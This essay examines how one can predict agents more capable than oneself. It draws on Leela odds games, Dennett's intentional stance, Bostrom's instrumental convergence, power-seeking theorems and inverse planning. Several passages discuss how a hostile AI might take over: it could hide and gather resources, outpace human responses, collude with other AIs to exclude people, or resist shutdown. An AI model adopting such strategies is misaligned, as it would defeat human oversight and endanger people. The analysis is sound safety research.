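In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needed a Lichess rating of about 2550 to break even with Leela playing without a queen, in games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move. He thought a typical international master, rated 2400 on the international federation's scale, should come out ahead, and a typical master, rated 2300, should come out behind. This puts Leela's strength without a queen at roughly 2350, about 850 points above the post's estimate for AlphaZero. Under the Elo formula, that difference raises the engine's expected score against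 a 2500-rated grandmaster from 0.3% to about 30%, so the grandmaster is still the favourite but can no longer count on winning each game. Kaufman thought Leela would win a match against Carlsen if it were missing only a knight.

These figures are for fast games, and the clock matters a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results of games in which Leela played without a rook:

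| Time per player | Average opponent | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

A performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula would predict the score a player actually got. Leela scored about 75% against opponents with an average rating of 2714, which gives it a performance rating of 2909. In the slow games, where its human opponents had time to find better moves, its performance rating was almost 600 points lower with the same handicap.

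Odds games also make surprising moves harder to interpret. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves. The stronger side often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up two more pawns, to create winning chances. So if Leela gives away a pawn, its opponent can't conclude that the sacrifice is sound, because it may only be a good bet against a human who is short of time.

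People have tested such forecasts with money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 challenge against a version of Leela that gives up its queen in return for a knight. The prize was for the first titled player with a Lichess rating over 2500 to win more games than they lost in 30 consecutive games, so a single upset wouldn't have been enough.

### Chaotic environments

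A chessboard stays the same until somebody moves a piece, but weather changes on its own and is *chaotic*, meaning that a tiny difference in its present state can grow into a large one. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days. An error of 0.1 degrees then grows to 10 degrees in

2 × log₂(10/0.1) ≈ 13 days.

An agent with measurements a thousand times more accurate can forecast only about 20 days further, the time it takes errors to double ten times. Greater intelligence might help the agent design better instruments, but it can't replace measurements that nobody has taken. One reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that even someone much smarter than a meteorologist would struggle to make a better one-off forecast of the weather a year ahead.

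Chaos therefore limits the agent as well as the modeller. If an agent's plan requires sunshine in London on a particular day next year, the modeller shouldn't be confident that the plan will work, however capable the agent is.

But an agent may not need to predict a chaotic system if it can keep correcting its course. The same reader suggested that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year in advance. The friend driving to the airport can't foresee every traffic jam, but he can turn off when he sees one. He would do far worse if he had to choose all his turns the night before. A modeller should therefore ask how quickly small errors grow and how often the agent can observe and correct them. Chaos is a much more serious obstacle when the agent has only one attempt.

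### From chess to superintelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. A page in its online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. Someone who plays against it can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same applies to AIs that act in the world. As these AIs get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will "reach whatever destination they were steering toward".

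A passenger who knows that the driver is excellent, but not where he is going, can't predict where the car will end up. Similarly, to predict that people will die, Yudkowsky and Soares need to say something about the AI's goals. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, they expect training to produce AIs with strange goals that nobody intended, and expect such AIs to see little use in keeping people around. One reason for the second claim is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals require the same means. The comparison with Stockfish supports neither claim, and only helps to explain why they think an AI would win if its goals conflicted with ours.

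*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that chess is a poor model even for such a conflict. Chess players can both see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. But generals often don't know where the enemy is, and scientists regularly get surprising results from their experiments. The reviewer thinks intelligence is often less of a bottleneck than the time and resources needed to try things out.

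The reviewer also sees a tension between Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the specifics of what evolution would produce and their expectation that a superintelligence will design new forms of life quickly. These claims are compatible, since predicting what an undirected process will produce is different from producing something on purpose. A plant breeder can't predict which mutations will occur but can still get sweeter maize by selecting the sweetest plants. But this takes her many seasons, which supports the reviewer's point about time.

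According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments because it would use advanced simulations and learn more from existing data. It would also design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

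Designing for uncertainty is probably the best part of this reply, because it could make an outcome predictable even when the details are not. An engineer doesn't need to know the exact weight of tomorrow's traffic if her bridge can carry five times the expected load. But such margins use resources, and they help only if she knows roughly how wrong her estimates could be.

Understanding AI's reviewer also points out that chess players start with equal resources, while an AI that tried to take over would start far behind governments and large companies. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi helped the Allies win the Second World War, but less intelligent political leaders remained in charge. Odds games model this situation better than ordinary chess. They suggest that a large capability gap can overcome a large handicap, but not every handicap, and that estimates of the limit can be wrong by hundreds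 of rating points.

Odds games leave out some things that could help the AI. One reader in the LessWrong discussion noted that the smarter side in a real conflict doesn't have to start fighting while it is weaker. It can hide, make allies and gather resources first. Another added that a chess program has to wait for its opponent to move, whereas a fast AI might act a thousand times before people could respond once. On the other hand, people might discover the AI's plan while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. One reader observed that intelligence would be little help against a missile heading for the AI's servers.

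The Understanding AI reviewer's most direct objection is that a person can avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a copy of the same program and playing its moves, which gives her about an even chance. Similarly, the reviewer expects people who face a hostile AI to have help from other AIs almost as capable. The relevant gap is then between the best AI and people advised by the second-best AI, and it may be small.

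Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these AIs on their side, so the AIs might cooperate with each other and exclude people. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. They disagree here about the AIs' goals rather than their capability. A copy of Stockfish is a reliable adviser because it looks for the best move for whichever side it is playing. The forecast that the most capable AI will get its way has little support if the other AIs would give equally honest advice, but having more of them doesn't help if they wouldn't.

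Some people argue that the world should favour intelligence even more than chess does. A comment on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests extrapolating from tic-tac-toe to chess, then to Go, a board game with far more possible positions, and then to richer domains. Superior intelligence gains nothing in tic-tac-toe but a great deal in chess. A reader in the LessWrong discussion compares people in real life to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets half the rules.

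This extrapolation is reasonable for tasks with many unexplored strategies, such as persuading people or finding flaws in software. It is less convincing for tasks where known physical laws set the limit. The Effective Altruism Forum post gives the example of energy. Any AI that wants to change the world needs a source of energy, and its heat engines are subject to the same maximum efficiency as ours. Between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, that maximum is 1 − 300/600, or 50%. A modeller can predict that no agent's engine will exceed this, even if she couldn't have designed the engine and doesn't know what the agent wants the power for.

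## How does one get from goals to predictions?

A passenger who knows that her driver wants to catch a flight can predict more than their arrival at the airport. She can also predict that he will buy petrol if the tank is nearly empty, and that he won't stop on the way to see a film. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett sets out its steps:

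1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett also gives rules for filling in the beliefs and desires. The modeller should assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If the driver has just passed a sign saying that a bridge is closed, the modeller assumes he knows it is closed. A false belief needs a special explanation, for example that somebody had turned the sign round. For people, the modeller starts with familiar desires, including survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and adds desires for whatever the agent believes to be a means to these. She assumes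 at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and assumes less rationality only where she has to.

The rule about beliefs is harder to follow when the agent is more capable than the predictor, because it will have noticed things that she hasn't. But she can usually assume that it knows at least what she would know in its place. A plan that works only if the agent overlooks something obvious to her will probably fail.

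### Prediction from physics and from design

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two others. In the *physical stance*, the modeller applies the laws of physics to what a thing is made of and what acts on it. A cook does this roughly when he predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the *design stance*, the modeller ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the design stance covers only designed behaviour, so the modeller has to return to physics to predict what the clock will do if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium.

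A modeller could take any of these stances towards Deep Blue. She could calculate the currents in its chips, which would take far more computation than the chess itself. She could work through its program, which would give her the exact move if she had enough computing power or time. Or she could ask which moves would help it win, which takes a few minutes and gives a vaguer answer. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett ranks the three by authority. A forecast from physics overrides one from design, which overrides one from goals, but the more authoritative forecasts usually take too much work to make.

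The intentional stance can also fit things for which it is useless. Dennett imagines attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to match. Applying the stance to a chess computer gives us predictions that we had no other practical way of making, and that can turn out to be wrong.

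### Patterns with errors in them

A forecast from goals ignores nearly everything about the agent and sometimes fails, so one might doubt that it captures anything real. Dennett begins his answer in *Real Patterns* with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed the same five black bars in every picture but made some dots the wrong color at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst.

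Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It may be shorter to send "five black bars" and a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it gives a description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description. If a proportion e of the dots is wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 900 × h(e) bits on average, where h is the function from Fano's inequality:

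| Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Mentioning the bars still shortens the description of the image when a third of the dots are wrong, but not when half are. At that point, by Dennett's test, the bars are no longer there.

Often the modeller doesn't need to predict the exceptions. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones predicts from the bars alone and accepts the errors, while Brown has found a complicated pattern among the errors and is wrong only 5% of the time. If Jones is wrong a third of the time and both make even-money bets of $1, Jones gains 33 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90 cents. But if Jones can place three bets while Brown is still calculating one, Jones gains about $1 on average in the time Brown gains 90 cents.

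A predictor can avoid far more computation when the pattern is an agent's pursuit of a goal. In principle, somebody could build a chess computer inside Conway's Game of Life. An observer predicting it from the rules of the grid would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess, and could read its symbols, would only have to look for White's best move, which would take almost no computation. Her forecast could fail if the program played badly or if stray debris on the grid broke the machine.

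Two such patterns can fit the same agent and still lead to different predictions. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones each have an account of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Both accounts predict her behaviour well over the long run, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is true, even after the event, since each has failed in places where the other succeeded. Even if Dennett is wrong about this, a goal that fits an agent's ordinary behaviour may give the wrong forecast in the case that matters most, and a good average record won't reveal this in advance.

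### What the agent will not do

Reasoning from a goal seldom identifies a single action. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. In *Real Patterns*, he says that a predictor using the intentional stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent of the legal moves".

Suppose a modeller uses a player's goal to narrow 33 legal moves to six, and considers the six equally likely. Her uncertainty falls from log₂ 33 ≈ 5.0 bits to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and her best guess is right one time in six. If she could do this for 40 moves in a row, there would still be 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹, possible sequences. The goal lets her predict the specific move only in a forced position, where every other move is clearly worse.

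Forecasts about people work the same way. Nobody can use the intentional stance to predict every purchase a share trader will make or the exact words of a politician's speech. But Dennett points out that we can be very confident that a particular trader won't buy shares in utilities today, or that a particular politician will side with the unions against his party.

When a modeller rules out a move, the reliability of that prediction depends on her reason for it. Yudkowsky, for example, predicts that Kasparov won't allow checkmate and, less reliably, that he won't give up his queen. A larger capability gap makes predictions based on her own impression that a move is bad less reliable, but it doesn't affect those she can prove. She should therefore keep the two kinds separate and expect most of her surprises to come from moves that only looked bad.

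Leaving out the details also lets a modeller link forecasts into a chain. Dennett, writing during the Cold War, asks what would follow if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. The president would confer with the cabinet and dismiss him, there would be a news conference, journalists would write about it, and readers would send letters to the editors. If each of five links has a 95% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 77% chance. The exact words at the cabinet meeting hardly affect what happens next, so the modeller doesn't need to predict them.

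A weak modeller who knows an agent's goals can predict its behaviour as well as a far stronger modeller who ignores them. Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by calculating the path of every particle. The Martian and a human observer overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Someone tells her he is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after many calculations, including that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

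### When nobody knows the goal

Dennett's starting list of desires suits people and many other animals, but it may not suit an AI. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that an AI need not care about food, injury or offspring. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. If that is right, the modeller can infer almost nothing about what an agent wants from the fact that it is very intelligent.

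She might try to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, which is a problem of its own. Bostrom gives three other grounds for prediction:

- *Design competence.* If the designers can give the agent a goal that it will stably pursue, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. A modeller who knows who will build the agent, and what they will want from it, can make this forecast before the agent exists.
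- *Inheritance.* An AI that somebody creates by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, even if its intelligence later increases.
- *Convergent instrumental reasons.* Some things help with so many different goals that the agent will probably seek them whatever its own goal is.

A forecast from design competence is only as reliable as the designers' ability to give an agent the goals they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present training methods to produce goals that nobody intended, so they would reject such a forecast for any AI built that way. Inheritance, which predicts that a copy of a human brain will keep that person's motives, applies to fewer agents, and Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. A language model that has learned from human writing is not a copy of anyone's brain, so one needs separate evidence about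 how human its motives are.

Predicting from convergent reasons requires the least knowledge of the particular agent. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, and he discusses five things that agents would seek. An agent that survives can go on working towards its goal, and one that keeps its present goal will still be working towards it later. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources all make success more likely. The agent needn't value any of these for its own sake. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which helps people with many of their goals although hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

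All five have exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it, for example by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting its partners verify this. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to become more intelligent. An agent may also stop needing some of the intelligence it has. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Resources may not be worth acquiring, especially if competitors already hold them.

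An agent with a modest goal may still want a lot of resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises its expected success has no reason to stop unless something else would serve its goal better. The argument fails if checking has a downside that the agent cares about, so the forecast depends on more than the stated goal.

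Bostrom thinks forecasts based on convergent reasons become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. He also warns that these forecasts don't make such an agent's behaviour easy to predict. A modeller may be able to foresee that an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown, but a superintelligence could do so in a way that has never occurred to her.

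### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Bostrom's argument is informal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues prove a related result for *Markov decision processes*, a type of mathematical model. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Its action determines the probabilities for the next state. A *reward function* gives every state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives the highest possible expected total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a far-sighted agent.

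To see how the result comes about, suppose a robot can either shut down for good or walk on to a junction, from which it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. Any four different numbers can be assigned as rewards to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. The highest number goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to a room in the other 18, so walking on is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions, whatever the four numbers are. With nine rooms the share would be 90%.

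Turner and colleagues generalise this to any environment in which one choice leads to a copy of everything the other choice offers, plus something more. They say that "most" reward functions favour the larger side, meaning most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, as in the robot example. Such structures are common where somebody can shut the agent down or destroy it, because shutdown leaves it with a single option.

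They also define the *power* of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. If it can stay or visit the other state, but must come straight back after each visit, the power approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

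So the theorem concerns an agent that sees everything relevant and chooses perfectly. How far ahead the agent looks also matters. When γ is 0, it considers only the reward of the next state, and in Turner and colleagues' main example the larger side then loses its advantage if the rewards are independent and identically distributed.

The robot's 75% doesn't estimate the probability that a real robot will resist shutdown, because designers don't assign rewards by shuffling them. If they give the robot a reward of 1 for shutting down and 0 for anything else, the optimal policy is to shut down. The 75% also comes entirely from the number of rooms, and would be 50% if the junction led to only one. To turn the theorem into a forecast, a modeller has to say which reward functions the designers are likely to choose and how the robot's real options correspond to states in the model.

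Different modelling choices can lead to quite different conclusions. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy essay, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. It argues that if her desires are random, we should not think her more likely than not to promote her own survival, improve her mind, develop technology or acquire resources. A critic might reply that the essay's models include no actions comparable to the ones Bostrom had in mind. The robot example does include shutdown, but it also assumes the extra options that make shutdown a poor choice.

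The theorem also assumes optimality, which makes it hard to apply to trained systems, and Turner and colleagues left that extension to future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and that the real world is not fully observable. They replace optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choices from one set of outcomes to another. They show that many ways of making decisions have this property and that it is enough to produce the same tendency. For instance, the robot doesn't have to find the best room, as long as changes to its settings can send it to any of the three rooms as easily as to shutdown. But the result compares possible settings, so the modeller still has to ask which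 ones the designers will use.

A trained system may also not aim for its reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, and the resulting system may plan for something else or hardly plan at all. Turner later concluded that focusing on optimal policies for a reward function had been a mistake. He thought the theorems were more informative about the goals an agent uses in its planning.

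Finally, power in this sense is very different from power over people. The formula measures only the options open to an agent, so a robot that stays switched on in an empty building has more power than one that shuts down. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems imply about the danger from AI. The theorem implies a threat to people only if one also assumes that taking options away from them would help the agent and that the agent could do so. The theorem gives a modeller a reason to expect a far-sighted planner with an unknown goal to avoid irreversible losses of options, but much less reason to expect this of a particular trained system.

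### Approving a successor

A designer sometimes knows the goal and has the agent's complete code, but still can't predict what the agent will do. This happens when a program rewrites itself or builds a more capable successor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about such successors *Vingean reflection*. They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to run an entire war and can invent unexpected strategies, so engineers couldn't check each of its decisions in advance.

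The designer can still prove things about actions she cannot name, such as that a chess program will play only legal moves. She wants to prove about a successor that "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then the goal is achieved". This statement refers to the successor's actions only through the phrase "for every action", without naming any of them.

The theory of *tiling agents*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013, asks whether a design can approve successors of the same design in this way, one generation after another, like tiles that repeat across a floor. The simplest model uses agents that act only on proof. Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let G be the statement that the goal is achieved. The condition on every agent is:

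take action b only if T proves "if I take b, then G".

Building a successor is also an action, so the parent must first prove that it leads to G. It would like to reason as follows:

1. Suppose the successor takes some action b.
2. According to its code, it does so only if T proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So if the successor takes b, then G. Since it does take b, the goal is achieved.

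This would let the parent approve the successor without knowing b. Unfortunately, the parent also does its reasoning in T, and T cannot establish step 3. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why. For any statement φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ itself. The proof is short:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add to T the axiom that φ is false, and call the larger theory T′. It follows in T′ that T does not prove φ.
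3. If T does not prove φ, then adding the axiom that φ is false cannot create a contradiction. So T′ has proved that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. So T′ contains a contradiction.
5. Since T contradicts the assumption that φ is false, T proves φ.

Now let φ be "if the successor takes b, then G". The parent can rely on the successor's proof about b only if T also proves φ without relying on the successor. The parent would have to find such a proof for every action the successor might take, which is the work that relying on the successor's proofs was meant to avoid. Soares and Fallenstein call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

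One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be a theory T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can then carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₀. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. But the theories get weaker with each generation, so a family of agents that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve only a hundred successors in a row. A later agent may still be faster and more capable in most respects, despite its weaker theory.

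Unlimited trust between the agents leads to a different failure, which Yudkowsky calls the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each day, an agent can press it or build a successor for the next day. The agent knows that its successor will act only if it can prove that somebody will eventually press the button. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that it can safely leave the job to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

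A deadline solves this particular problem, but open-ended goals don't have one. If somebody has to press the button within a hundred days, the last agent can't pass the job on, and a hundred theories are enough to link the first agent to the last.

Soares and Fallenstein say that work on these small models has reached "partial solutions", and that many of the same obstacles reappear when agents use early versions of probabilistic logic instead of proof. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues learn to trust their own later probabilities, but this guarantee, like their others, holds only in the long run. The research has therefore not given designers a method for approving a real successor.

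Even a complete proof would cover only the effects that the designer's model of the world includes. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A designer whose model left out nearby computers could have considered every action in the model and still missed this one.

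## Can an observer learn an agent's goals from its behaviour?

An observer has to know an agent's goals to make predictions from them. If nobody can reliably say what the agent wants, the observer has to infer it from what the agent has done. For example, a passenger who doesn't know where her driver is going might infer that he is heading to the airport when he takes the airport exit.

The formal version is called *inverse planning*, and it runs Dennett's intentional stance in reverse. The observer lists the goals the agent might have. For each one, she works out how likely an agent with that goal would be to act as this agent did, and then applies Bayes' rule:

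P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

Here P(goal) is the probability she gave the goal before she started watching, and ∝ means that she must scale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be going to the airport or the stadium, and he makes three turns. A driver bound for the airport would make each turn with a probability of 0.8, and one bound for the stadium with a probability of 0.4. The three turns together have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 for the airport and 0.4³ = 0.064 for the stadium. The probability that he is going to the airport is therefore 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064), or 89%.

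She can then predict his next action by averaging over the goals. If the same figures apply to the next turn, the probability that he makes it is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4, or about 76%. She can also predict what he will do in situations she has never seen him in, such as when a road is closed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when its surroundings changed, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*.

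The figures of 0.8 and 0.4 must come from a model of how agents plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), assumes that an agent usually takes the shortest route to its goal but sometimes doesn't. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected length of the route to the goal after taking that action. If β is 2, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to choose an action as one that makes the route one step longer, but only 1.6 times as likely if β is 0.5. If the model didn't allow for mistakes, a single detour could permanently rule out the true goal.

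### How well the method matches human judgement

To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch 99 short animations of a dot moving across a grid. The experimenters described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had been heading for at an earlier point.

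The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Assumption about the goal | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Subgoal | The agent may visit one other place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Changing goal | It may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
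| Last move | It is probably whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model did best both times, but the last-move rule, which uses only the latest step, came close. The two differed most in trials where the dot went round the end of the wall although there was a gap. The gap was the short way to B, so a dot heading for B should have used it. Viewers therefore rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps fitted both equally well, which the last-move rule did not predict. If the dot then turned towards B, viewers changed their minds at once, while the fixed-goal model kept giving A the higher probability.

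These results are good evidence that people's judgements about simple movements resemble inverse planning, but much weaker evidence that an observer can work out an unfamiliar agent's goal. The correlations measure how well the models agree with people, not whether either is right. The viewers also had only three goals to choose from and could see the whole maze, including which routes were short.

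An observer who is weaker than the agent lacks this last advantage. To estimate P(actions | goal), she has to judge which actions serve the goal, and she is bad at this. Suppose she is watching Kasparov play chess. She is 99% sure that he is trying to win and thinks there is a 1% chance that he is trying to lose. He then sacrifices his queen. She can't see the point, so she puts the probability of this move at 0.1% if he wants to win and 20% if he wants to lose. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 67% sure that he is trying to lose, even if the sacrifice is one of his best moves.

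The observer can protect herself by learning from results instead of moves. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, and a player who delivers it in 95 games out of 100 presumably wants to. But this method requires many finished games, and someone trying to learn a new AI system's goals may not want to wait for the results.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

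"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function fits every behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, meaning the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. In a less artificial example, a beginner who loses nearly all his chess games may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding.

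We would normally dismiss the strange explanations as contrived. Occam's razor recommends the simplest explanation that fits, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. But some very odd pairs turn out to be among the simplest:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else;
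- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.

The argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it. With a few extra lines, a description of the pair is therefore a description of the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
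2. Each of the odd pairs consists of that shortest description plus a few lines.
3. So no sensible pair can be much shorter than the odd ones.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even let an observer tell a goal from its opposite. The observer can take any sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but it implies that the agent wants the opposite and always acts against what it wants.

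Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for people the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people want would have to include the size of the effect for each good. This part of the argument is a conjecture and may not apply to simpler agents. For a chess program, "it wants to win and searches like this" could be about as short as any description of its play.

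The theorem is a serious problem for someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, but less of one for a forecaster. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so every pair that fits gives her the same forecasts. The ambiguity becomes a problem for her when something changes that the record doesn't cover, such as the agent's ability. After a year of lessons, the beginner will win more often if he wants to win, but will go on losing if he wants to lose. Someone who has watched an AI system and must predict its more capable successor faces the same problem, even if she can assume that the goal will stay the same.

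Watching for longer removes some kinds of ambiguity. If the agent chooses perfectly, observing it in enough different environments can narrow down the reward function until only harmless differences remain, such as doubling all the rewards. But more observation doesn't help if the observer knows neither the goal nor the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* because nobody can learn them from observation alone. The formula with β contains such an assumption, that agents make mistakes at random and make serious ones less often. It can mislead an observer when the mistakes are systematic. For example, many smokers who want to quit still buy cigarettes every day.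 Suppose an observer thinks that a man who wants to quit buys cigarettes on 30% of days, and a man who wants to go on smoking buys them on 70%. If she starts with equal odds and sees a man buy them ten days in a row, she will put the odds that he wants to go on smoking at about 4,800 to 1.

Other researchers have estimated particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the agent's preferences. This is reasonable for people, because psychologists have studied their common mistakes for decades. An AI system may make quite different mistakes, so an observer has less reason to trust assumptions that work for people.

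### When the observer knows the goal but not the beliefs

Knowing the goal isn't always enough, because an agent also acts on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines an agent that always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. Utility is a number from 0 to 1. The observer can see how much utility each decision produced in the past, but she can't see the agent's model. The paper's results use three definitions:

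- An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each decision there are correct.
- It is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision looks better in every model that fits the evidence.
- It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all decisions but one.

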